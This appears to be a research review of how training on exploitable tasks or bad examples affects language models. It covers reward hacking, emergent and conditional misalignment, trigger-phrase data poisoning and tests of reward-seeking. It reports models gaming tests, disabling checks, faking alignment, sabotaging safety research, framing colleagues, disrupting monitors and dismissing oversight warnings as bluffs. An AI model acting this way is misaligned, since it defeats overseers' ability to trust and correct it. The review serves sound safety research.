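In these games the rewarded goal is also the intended one, so an agent that keeps going to the corner isn't doing what its developers wanted. With a broken test, the reward conflicts with the developers' intent. The intended motive then corresponds to the corner, because it earns the reward on nearly every task. Whatever earns the extra point on broken tasks corresponds to the cheese. On this reading the thresholds are mildly reassuring. When 1% of levels contained conflicts, agents in two of the three mazes kept the goal that usually worked, and a developer with a few broken tests would want a model to do the same.

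But the cheese is a visible object, so an agent can learn to approach it without any notion of reward. The experiments show how often two goals must conflict before the rewarded one wins, but not whether an agent would adopt reward itself as a goal. To test that, a researcher would have to move the reward from the cheese to something else, give the agent a way to find out, and see whether it followed the reward or kept going to the cheese.

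Language models also differ from the mouse in what they try early in training. An untrained mouse moves at random and will sometimes bump into the cheese, so training has something to reinforce in the rare levels. A language model may never try to special-case a test, and the intended motive would then be safer than we would expect from the maze results. But it may also work out what will score well the first time it meets a broken test, and it could then learn from far fewer conflicts than the mouse needs.

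The maze scores also can't distinguish a narrow rule from a change of motive. An agent that goes to the corner unless it sees cheese elsewhere behaves exactly like one that always goes to the cheese. Some of the trained agents do seem to have learned a collection of narrow rules. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent from each Cheese in the Corner training set-up in a single maze, placing the cheese in each open square in turn. Some agents reached the cheese in most squares but failed in others, which would be surprising if they had a single, general motive to find cheese.

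## What does a small share of bad examples do to a language model?

Unlike the mice in the mazes, a language model has read about cheats and villains long before it meets a bad training example. Researchers have studied the effect of a few such examples mostly through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written answers. If a share $m$ of those answers are bad, training minimises

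$$L(\theta)=-m\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-(1-m)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the bad or the good examples.

The share of bad examples, $m$, differs from the divergence rate, $d$. When $d$ is 20%, a fifth of episodes favour reward-seeking and the rest favour neither motive. When $m$ is 20%, a fifth of examples favour misbehaviour, but the rest usually favour good behaviour, because a malicious model would have answered them differently. Good examples therefore counteract a broad change in the model more than sound tasks do in reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning shows the model the bad answer directly, whereas reinforcement learning can strengthen a bad answer only after the model has tried it.

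*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as misbehaviour that spreads from the subject of the fine-tuning examples to unrelated prompts and that a loss of ability doesn't fully explain. Researchers discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

### How large a share causes broad misbehaviour?

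Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers with different proportions of incorrect ones. They asked the model 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the coding answers were insecure, but it took only 25% when the bad answers were subtly wrong health advice.

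The researchers also looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They named one feature the "toxic persona" because it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. The feature was already substantially more active when only 5% of the code or health answers were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. A small share of bad examples had evidently changed something general inside the model, but the experiment doesn't show whether so small a change ever affects what the model does.

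Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o and found noticeable moral effects only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong. For code, they found no such effects at any share of wrong answers. But the paper also reports a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers when 10% to 25% were wrong, so it is weak support for any particular threshold. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that reported rates depend on the dataset, the model, the training set-up and the judge that scores the answers.

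None of these thresholds is a divergence rate, because when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, the other three quarters trained the model to answer the same kind of question correctly. So a developer can't conclude from them that reinforcement learning is safe as long as fewer than a quarter of the tasks are broken.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

The tests so far used ordinary questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also asked questions that resembled the bad training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish or seafood and contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves. The rest were sound recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 1.4% when asked about guests at a seafood dinner party, and 8.7% when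 the user felt bored on a fishing trip. It gave none when the same questions didn't mention fish or the sea.

The authors call this conditional misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt resembles the bad training examples. The behaviour was less confined to such prompts in GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, which misbehaved on several ordinary questions when only 10% of its training recipes were poisonous.

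In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, which made it look like the coding examples, the rate rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and only 25.0% for the one trained on 90%. The shares of insecure code are not divergence rates either, because every helpful conversation directly trained the model to behave well.

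The results support the idea that bad examples can change a model's behaviour only in similar situations. GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes behaved as usual on ordinary questions and did as well as before on a test of truthfulness. If broken programming tasks had the same effect, a model might special-case tests in situations like the leap-year task and remain trustworthy elsewhere.

But when the cue is present, a model can do worse things than its training examples show. The examples in the second experiment contained insecure code. With the cue, models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and lied about subjects unrelated to code. This was closer to a change of motive confined to one kind of situation than to a narrow rule like matching a wrong test. A developer who finds that a model cheats only on broken tests would still need to check what else it does when a prompt looks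 like a broken test.

Dubiński and colleagues think reward hacking is less inherently harmful than writing insecure code, but there is some evidence that it can have the same effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, 20% of which showed an assistant gaming the stated criteria for a task. Those examples included a standing instruction that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to general questions 15.7% of the time when that instruction was present, compared with about 7% before fine-tuning. The rate did not rise with an ordinary instruction.

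### What keeps the misbehaviour behind the cue?

Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, explain conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation, like the link between waterbirds and watery backgrounds. If every prompt about security comes with a bad answer and no other prompt does, the model's behaviour can come to depend on whether a prompt mentions security. They mixed 600 examples of bad advice into 5,400 ordinary conversations, then put one sentence about the user's situation before each general question. For a model trained on bad legal advice, for example, that sentence would be about the user's legal affairs.

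Mixing good examples with the bad advice does not seem necessary to confine a model's misbehaviour to certain prompts. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models only on harmful medical advice. Every training prompt included a request to put the answer between a pair of formatting tags. The models later misbehaved on general questions when the prompt included that request, but almost never when it didn't.

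| Bad examples | Share | Model | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code | 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Bad security advice | 10% | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 11.5% |
| Bad legal advice | 10% | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.4% | 16.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 10% | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7% | 22.0% |
| Bad medical advice with tags | 100% | Three models | 0.0–1.0% | 12.2–22.8% |

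The first two rows are from Dubiński and colleagues, the next three from Mai and Kaczér, and the last from Saxena. Containment was weaker when Saxena used risky financial advice, with models misbehaving in 6% to 16% of answers even without the tags. Saxena attributes this to ideas such as risk and return appearing throughout general knowledge, which makes bad financial advice harder to isolate.

If this carries over to reinforcement learning, whether cheating stays confined to broken tests depends more on how recognisable those tests are than on how rare they are. Cheating learned on contradictory tests should then spread less than cheating learned on lenient ones, because contradictory tests are easier to recognise.

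Mai and Kaczér also found a way to narrow the conditions under which the models misbehaved. They added a sentence from the fine-tuning prompts to the start of some ordinary requests with good answers, so that the model saw the cue together with good behaviour. This cut misaligned answers to prompts with a cue to between 2.0% and 4.1%. The models still gave bad advice in 83% to 93% of cases when asked about the trained subject, so they kept the narrow behaviour but mostly lost the broader malicious behaviour. The equivalent for the coding model would be to add training tasks that look like the broken one but reward honest code.

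Later training on good examples can also hide the problem. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal on their test. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers then nearly disappeared when the prompt contained no cue, but with the coding instruction as a cue, the model still gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it. A developer who didn't know about the insecure code would be unlikely to look for this small remaining effect.

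### Why a broad lesson can be easier than a narrow one

It is odd that a model learns malice from bad medical advice when it could simply learn to give such advice. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, 2025) investigated why. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions and bad advice on about 60% of medical ones.

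Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. When a sixth of the examples were bad, the model still became broadly misaligned. With one bad example to every twelve good ones, the model was no longer broadly misaligned, but it had also hardly learned to give bad medical advice, doing so less than 5% of the time.

To get the narrow lesson alone, the researchers had to penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour on other subjects. That produced a model that gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. They compared this narrow solution with the general one in three ways:

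- The general solution fitted the medical examples better, and with a smaller change to the model's parameters.
- Random disturbances to the learned parameters damaged the narrow solution more.
- When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned into the general one.

In the comments under the post, one of the researchers suggested why the general solution might fit better even on medical questions. A model that has learned to give bad answers only to medical questions has to decide whether each question is medical. Suppose it is 95% sure and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95. Its loss is $-\ln 0.95\approx 0.05$, while a model that always gives bad answers has a loss near zero. If the narrow model mistakes a medical question for a non-medical one and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.01, its loss on that example is about 4.6. A few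 such mistakes could outweigh many correct decisions. The post doesn't test this hypothesis directly.

The dilution result seems to conflict with Mai and Kaczér's. Once bad examples made up 10% of the training data, their models reliably gave bad advice on the trained subject but still behaved well on ordinary questions. The choice of good examples may explain the difference. Soligo and colleagues used good advice on other subjects, which reads much like medical advice, while Mai and Kaczér used everyday conversations, which are easier to tell apart from medical advice.

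Good examples are less likely to suppress reward-seeking than malice. Malice fits the bad examples easily but the good ones badly, so a model trained on both learns to be malicious only when a cue is present. A malicious coding model would similarly lose reward if it sabotaged sound tasks. A reward-seeking model passes those tasks, so training on them discourages reward-seeking only if reasoning about the score makes the model slower or less accurate. If reward-seeking is also easier to learn than a rule about broken tests, sound tasks would do little to contain it. Whether it is easier depends on how well the model already represents the idea of pursuing a score, which experiments on malice can't establish.

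### Cheating demonstrations before reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune a model on another model's solutions before they begin reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a few of those solutions cheat. In their task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can therefore solve the puzzle, change the target to an easier one, or rewrite the test to always pass. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately and did not use that result in the reward.

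They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as a developer without a second check would. About 1.2% of these (about 187) were cheats. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally did when it couldn't find a solution.

The researchers first put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned models on the o4-mini solutions before reinforcement learning. Several that had not hacked before now learned to do so within 100 training steps, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended up hacking in more than 96% of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero after fine-tuning on the same solutions, and two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%.

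The demonstrations changed the starting propensity, $p$. If a model cheats in 1.2% of attempts, a batch of 32 puzzles with eight attempts at each contains about three cheats for training to reinforce. The 1.2% is not a divergence rate, because every puzzle in the reinforcement learning stage was exploitable. In the earlier formula, $dg=qf(1-h)$, the exploitable share $q$ was 1 throughout.

In a control run, the researchers removed the cheating demonstrations and repeated the reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles honestly. Always cheating would have earned it another 0.22 in reward per episode, 22 times the pressure in the leap-year example. That pressure had almost no effect, evidently because the model hardly ever tried the exploit.

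Khalifa and colleagues next varied the share of cheating demonstrations in sets of 2,000 demonstrations, using three small models. The table shows the approximate share of attempts in which each model hacked once its hacking rate levelled off.

| Model | 5% of demonstrations cheat | 10% or 20% cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

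Models that saw 5% bad examples were also the slowest to start hacking. Plain gradient ascent would produce the same order. Under it, a model that starts with a 5% propensity to hack would take nearly four times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 20%. The models in this experiment were trained with GRPO, which would narrow the gap.

Honest demonstrations can also reduce hacking. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that hacked without any demonstrations, did so in about 60% of attempts. After fine-tuning on a set in which 5% of the solutions cheated, it hacked in only 19%. It had presumably learned to solve more puzzles from the other 95%, so it had less to gain from cheating.

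The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. Of the Qwen2.5-7B solutions that passed the visible tests in the HumanEval benchmark, 3% cheated before any of this training and 38% did after it. In the puzzles this model had always rewritten the test, but here the trained models typically hard-coded the expected answers, so they had learned more than one way to cheat. However, the HumanEval prompt closely resembled the training prompt and included the same statement that the model would earn a reward only if the test passed. This may therefore be another case of bad behaviour triggered by a cue.

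### Does the share matter, or the count?

In the largest experiments on poisoned training data, the size of the dataset had little effect on how many poisoned documents were needed to change a model's behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 of these documents, but not when it included 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

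The same held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well the attack worked.

Khalifa and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from their own results that the share does matter, and suggest that their models needed a higher concentration because they were smaller. Size can't be the main reason, because the smallest model in the poisoning experiments had a fifth as many parameters as their smallest. Their comparison of 5% and 20% also can't separate the effect of the share from that of the count, because each set contained 2,000 demonstrations and the number of bad ones therefore rose from 100 to 400.

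Llama-3.2-3B hacked in less than 20% of attempts after training on 15,599 demonstrations, of which about 187 (1.2%) were cheats. In another experiment, it hacked in about 80% of attempts after training on 2,000 demonstrations, of which 100 (5%) were cheats. Fewer cheats had a larger effect when they made up more of the data. The larger set also contained more honest demonstrations, which may explain part of the difference.

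Whether a cue marks the bad examples would explain why the two groups disagree. Suppose first that nothing in the prompt distinguishes the bad examples from the good ones, and let $r$ be the probability that the model gives a bad answer. The loss is

$$-m\ln r-(1-m)\ln(1-r)$$

which is lowest at $r=m$. A model that fits the data perfectly misbehaves 1.2% of the time if 1.2% of the examples are bad, whether there are two thousand examples or two million. The share decides the outcome.

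If a cue appears in every bad example and in no good one, the best fit is to misbehave whenever the cue appears and never otherwise, whatever share of the examples is bad. Whether the model learns the connection depends only on how many bad examples it has seen. A trigger phrase is a cue of this kind. In the puzzles, the only cue was that o4-mini tended to cheat when it got stuck, and a model reading a new puzzle can't easily tell whether o4-mini would have got stuck on it.

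By this reasoning, whether a model learns a narrow rule about contradictory tests should depend mainly on how many such tests it is trained on, and adding sound tasks won't stop it from learning the rule. Whether it develops a general tendency to misbehave should depend on the share of bad examples, provided that the good examples discourage that tendency.

Clean examples can even strengthen a response to a cue. Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. A copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. Another copy, trained on these lists plus 100,000 written for other users without the instruction, answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the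 effect was strongest when 30% came from the model instructed to answer in German, and it disappeared at 0% and 100%.

They explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose, for example, that the tendency to speak German is the sum of a part due to the task (continuing a list) and a part due to the name Michael, and that the task is three times as prominent as the name. If the two always occur together, the smallest weights that fit the data assign 9/10 of the tendency to the task and 1/10 to the name. Mentioning Michael in a question about something else then triggers only 1/10 of the tendency. Adding lists from other users, which aren't continued in German, shifts the whole tendency to the name.

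The effect still required a minimum number of unusual examples. In a similar experiment with old-fashioned bird names, 600 unusual examples among many clean ones made another model, Gemma-3-4b, answer like someone from the nineteenth century 77% of the time when the prompt contained the cue. With 100 unusual examples and the same total, the rate was about 8%. Clean examples had the largest effect when they closely resembled the unusual ones in task and format, as sound programming tasks resemble broken ones. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create the problem by adding the batch to the rest of the data.

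## Does reinforcement learning on exploitable tasks produce a reward-seeker or a set of tricks?

Several groups have let language models learn to exploit their training tasks through reinforcement learning, then tested whether the models' behaviour changed on unrelated tasks. In most of these experiments every training task was exploitable, so they don't show what happens when only one task in a hundred is. They are still the best evidence on whether a model rewarded for cheating acquires a new motive or only learns how to cheat.

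### When hacking led to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They trained models on exploitable coding tasks from Anthropic's production training and told them about the exploits, either in the prompt or by first training them on made-up documents. Models that learned to hack then misbehaved in situations unrelated to passing tests, pretending to share their developers' aims, cooperating with malicious people and sabotaging safety research.

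Preventing the hacking stopped the misbehaviour from spreading, and so did varied safety training. A third remedy is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploits are acceptable. This remedy is the most informative about motives, because the model still hacks and collects the reward, but the misbehaviour doesn't spread.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both results with the open model Llama-3.3-70B. All 103 of its programming problems had incorrect tests, so every episode resembled the leap-year task and honest code could never pass. The prompt hinted at the exploits. After one pass through the problems (24 updates), the models that had learned to hack did so in nearly every attempt. They also misbehaved more on unrelated tests as their hacking increased rapidly, while models that never learned to hack did not. In one of these tests,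 the model could frame a human colleague for breaking the law. Because the problems didn't repeat, memorized answers can't explain the hacking.

When the prompt said that hacking counted as aligned behaviour, the models still hacked but otherwise misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to hack. With that instruction, the episodes were no longer divergent. The wider misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on whether the model treats cheating as forbidden, not only on the reward for cheating.

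Inoculation may also tie the hacking itself to the instruction. Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence to their training prompts suggesting that the test would pass if the model made no errors. Two models hacked in nearly every attempt when the prompt included the sentence, and almost never once the researchers removed it.

Jose and Stastny also tried reassuring the model before reinforcement learning. They trained it on about 56,000 made-up documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model endorsed this view when questioned, even under pressure, but reinforcement learning then made it more misaligned than the models trained without the documents. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association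 between hacking and bad behaviour.

Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute got more mixed results in 2026. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on competitive programming problems with three exploits. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most settings. When the models had only read about the exploits in made-up documents, the Olmo models learned to hack and the GPT-OSS models did not.

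Some of these models later misbehaved, but not reliably. In the prompted runs that produced the worst transcripts, the overall misbehaviour score was between 4.0% and 6.4%. Most of the misbehaviour came from two tests, in which a model could disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. One small Olmo model trained on the documents framed its colleague in up to 65% of cases. But in two of the four models, the documents had already increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, so hacking can't have caused all of it.

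### Two models that learned to hack and little else

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a varied collection of exploitable coding tasks without telling the models about the exploits. They used no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily, although Kimi was less inclined to hack at the start and harder to train.

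In earlier experiments, a few exploits usually worked on every task, so a model could repeat them without reading the problem. Yudelson and Ivanov included tasks that seemed to require a fresh exploit each time. But GPT-OSS found a way to disable the checks on one class of these tasks, so it could reuse the same exploit across that class. It often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before disabling the checks. Kimi hacked too, but never said it was going to cheat.

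The habit carried over to some new tasks. Both models attempted exploits much more often than before on several collections of tasks they hadn't trained on, including one that involved playing chess against a strong program. In an environment where a model could try to get more computing power than it was allowed, the researchers saw exploits other than the one they expected.

The models' wider behaviour hardly changed. Yudelson and Ivanov ran the six misbehaviour tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues, and the scores were close to zero before and after training. The one exception was Kimi, which sometimes disrupted a monitor both before and after training. Automated interviews and long conversations with the models also revealed nothing worrying.

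Partway through training, the researchers then added an instruction saying that hacking was unacceptable and a sign of a broken, misaligned model. They did this because they thought a model rewarded for defying the instruction might learn to be bad in general. The hacking rate dipped but soon recovered, and the model never mentioned the instruction in its reasoning. Its scores on the misbehaviour tests did not change.

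Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that their models learned a set of strategies and a slight inclination to use them, but no general drive to maximise reward. Their main evidence is that the models improved mostly on coding tasks and where the scoring was obvious, whereas a model with a general drive should have improved wherever there was a score to game. In a maze environment, for example, the models could have searched the file system and found the code that set the reward. They rarely searched for it, but they exploited it when they found it. More often they tried the first exploit they found and stopped.

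That evidence could also fit a model that seeks reward but is bad at finding it. Yudelson and Ivanov concede that limited ability may explain part of the pattern. They also used a small length penalty, which may have discouraged long searches. Nearly all their training tasks involved software, so the strategies may have suited software best. They add that the training may have been too short or poorly tuned, and that a longer run could have produced more consistent reward-seeking.

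Comparing how often a model cheats when asked and when not asked can separate its ability to cheat from its inclination. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* makes this comparison for models fine-tuned on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the tasks and Qwen fewer than 5%. The two were about equally able to cheat on unfamiliar tasks, but only GPT-OSS was much inclined to. The same comparison on Yudelson and Ivanov's models would show whether they lacked the ability or the inclination.

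*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also found that learned exploits transferred "in structured but limited ways". It used four environments with different kinds of flaw, including one where the model could alter an exposed score and one where it graded its own answers.

| Study | Models | Exploitable training tasks | Researchers described exploits first | Misbehaviour on unrelated tests |
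|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Production tasks with exploits | Yes | Broad |
| UK AI Security Institute | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | All | Yes | Some, varying between runs |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | All | Yes | Clear increase |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b | All | No | Almost none |

In all three experiments where misbehaviour spread, the researchers had first described the exploits to the model. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that such descriptions may teach a model to treat hacking as a single trait, which it already associates with malice. A model that finds exploits by trial and error may instead learn them as separate skills. If so, the experiment where misbehaviour did not spread is the better guide to training runs in which nobody mentions exploits. However, the experiments also differed in their models, tasks and training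 methods, which could explain the different results.

The choice of model probably matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open models became consistently misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. But Yudelson and Ivanov found that both of their models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad examples, so the models were capable of becoming misaligned even though learning to hack through reinforcement learning didn't cause it.

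### What a hack does not reveal

So far the evidence on motives has been indirect, because none of these researchers could tell from a hack why the model did it. Turner argued in a 2022 essay that reward is not what trained agents pursue. When language models later began to cheat on tests, many readers took the cheating as a refutation. Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two things. Specification gaming is finding an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected answers into a program. Reward optimization is trying to raise the reward for its own sake. Nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming, which a model can do without caring about reward.

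Turner cites an earlier Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude, step by step, to alter its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But a model might avoid tampering because it expects to get caught or has learned that tampering is forbidden, so the low rate doesn't rule out a weaker interest in reward. Turner also thinks reward optimization is more likely now than in 2022, partly because language models already understand the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

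A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may be seeking reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. The reasoning can also omit the model's motive. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model led to more runs in which the model hacked while its written reasoning described ordinary problem-solving.

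Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* treats novel hacks as a more telling sign because they suggest that a model is looking for any way to score well. Yudelson and Ivanov's models found some unexpected exploits, which is evidence for a general drive, but they tended to give up after one attempt, which is evidence against a strong one. Redwood Research thinks misbehaviour in current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking but is still somewhat incoherent. It also expects much of the risk to come from models that are only partly fitness-seeking. For such models, the choice between a reward-seeker and a set of tricks is too simple.

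### Reasoning about graders when hacking is rare

Real training runs contain fewer successful hacks than these experiments, and one of those runs is directly relevant to what happens when conflicts are rare. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, such as whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its work.

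Metagaming increased during the run, both on difficult engineering tasks and on alignment tests. In the alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment training. The model also searched more often for the program that would grade it. In one test, its reasoning about oversight grew while the total length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain that increase.

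Incentives affected this reasoning. In one test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would stop its deployment, and it discussed being evaluated more as the run went on. This increase did not appear in a variant where scoring *below* the threshold would stop deployment, which gave the model no reason to do badly on purpose.

Throughout this period, successful reward hacking remained very rare in all the training environments. OpenAI also found no sign of the malicious character that appears in models fine-tuned on bad examples. The model often took misaligned actions in the tests, but in the example measured in the most detail, it did so about as often at the end of the run as at the beginning.

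The result is some evidence against the view that thinking about graders spreads only through rewarded cheating. One possible explanation, suggested earlier, is that thinking about graders also improves a model's work on sound tasks. If so, repairing every broken test would remove only part of the pressure towards it.

There are other explanations. The divergence rate may be higher than the rate of successful hacks, because a grader can differ from its developers over style or ambiguous instructions without anyone calling the result a hack. The few successful hacks may also have had a large effect, or the monitors may have missed some. OpenAI's observations aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. They also come mostly from one run, although metagaming also increased during more recent runs.

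Later safety training reduced metagaming much more in some tests than in others. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of responses. In a test where the model could falsify records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet say whether metagaming fell in the second test because the model changed its reasons for behaving well or because it stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

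### Tests that set reward against the developers' wishes

To find out whether thoughts about a grader affect behaviour, a researcher can change what the model believes the grader wants. This is the idea behind the test described earlier, in which two copies of a model read made-up documents that give the grader and a rival authority opposite preferences. The full account, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measures the effect as a difference between the copies:

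$$\text{grader gap}=\Pr(f\mid \text{grader wants } f,\ \text{rival does not})-\Pr(f\mid \text{rival wants } f,\ \text{grader does not})$$

Here $f$ is a feature of the model's output, such as one of two equivalent ways of writing a list in Python. The gap is zero if the model ignores both authorities and 100 percentage points if it always follows the grader.

The researchers applied this test to versions of o3 from the same run, testing honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the company's leadership wanted honesty. When the documents swapped these preferences, it broke its promise only 9% of the time. For an early version, the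 figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 points in a run with very few successful hacks.

This is much better evidence of reward-seeking than a hack or a line of reasoning, because the documents changed only the model's beliefs about who wanted what. The evidence is still limited, because most of the tasks were short and models don't always recall the documents when they need them. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, so a large gap in coding doesn't show that the model seeks reward everywhere.

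They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. On the Python feature, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for a model based on GPT-OSS-120b, and from 2 to 15 for one based on Kimi K2.5. The made-up documents never mentioned the exploits from training, so Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders and not just a few narrow hacks.

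Yudelson and Ivanov drew almost the opposite conclusion about hackers built from the same two base models. The two groups may have tested different trained models, but their results are compatible even if the models were the same. Højmark and colleagues told the model what the grader would reward, and satisfying the grader took no more effort than choosing a different style. Yudelson and Ivanov's harder tests required the model to discover what would score well. Both results would be expected from a model that satisfies a grader once it has found or been told how, but doesn't work hard to find out. Yudelson and Ivanov's models did take the highest-scoring action in some environments once they had come across it. Such a model would have a general preference for scoring well but little persistence in pursuing it, which would put it between a set of tricks and the determined reward-seeker of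 the theoretical arguments.

A simpler kind of test openly offers reward for disobeying an instruction. In *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the model receives an instruction about which number to write and a hint that it will earn the reward by disobeying and writing an odd number. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model. It sometimes did so even when the prompt stated that exploiting the hint would be misaligned. When the prompt warned that people would review any response that exploited the hint, the model sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

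A commenter saw this as an honest test of the kind described earlier, which only a model close to a pure reward-seeker would fail. The post's author disagreed, arguing that training had so far given the model little reason to look well-behaved and that companies rarely hold back a model over such minor misbehaviour. The model also often convinced itself that nobody would notice or that the developers secretly wanted it to take the hint. Tests of this kind can therefore distinguish a model that follows reward from one that follows instructions, but they are much worse at showing why a model seeks reward.

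### Changing the share of exploitable tasks

None of these experiments varied how often the training tasks rewarded cheating, but *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) came close. It used a network of about 100,000 parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, which learned to multiply single digits on 64 problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64.

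Before reinforcement learning, about 12.8% of the network's rewarded answers were wrong. When a different wrong answer was rewarded on each problem, training cut this share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was rewarded on every problem, the share averaged 16.0% after training but varied widely between runs. The contrast was sharper with GRPO, which compares attempts within a group. Training reduced the share of wrong answers when the same one was rewarded on few problems and increased it when that answer was rewarded on more than about 27% of them.

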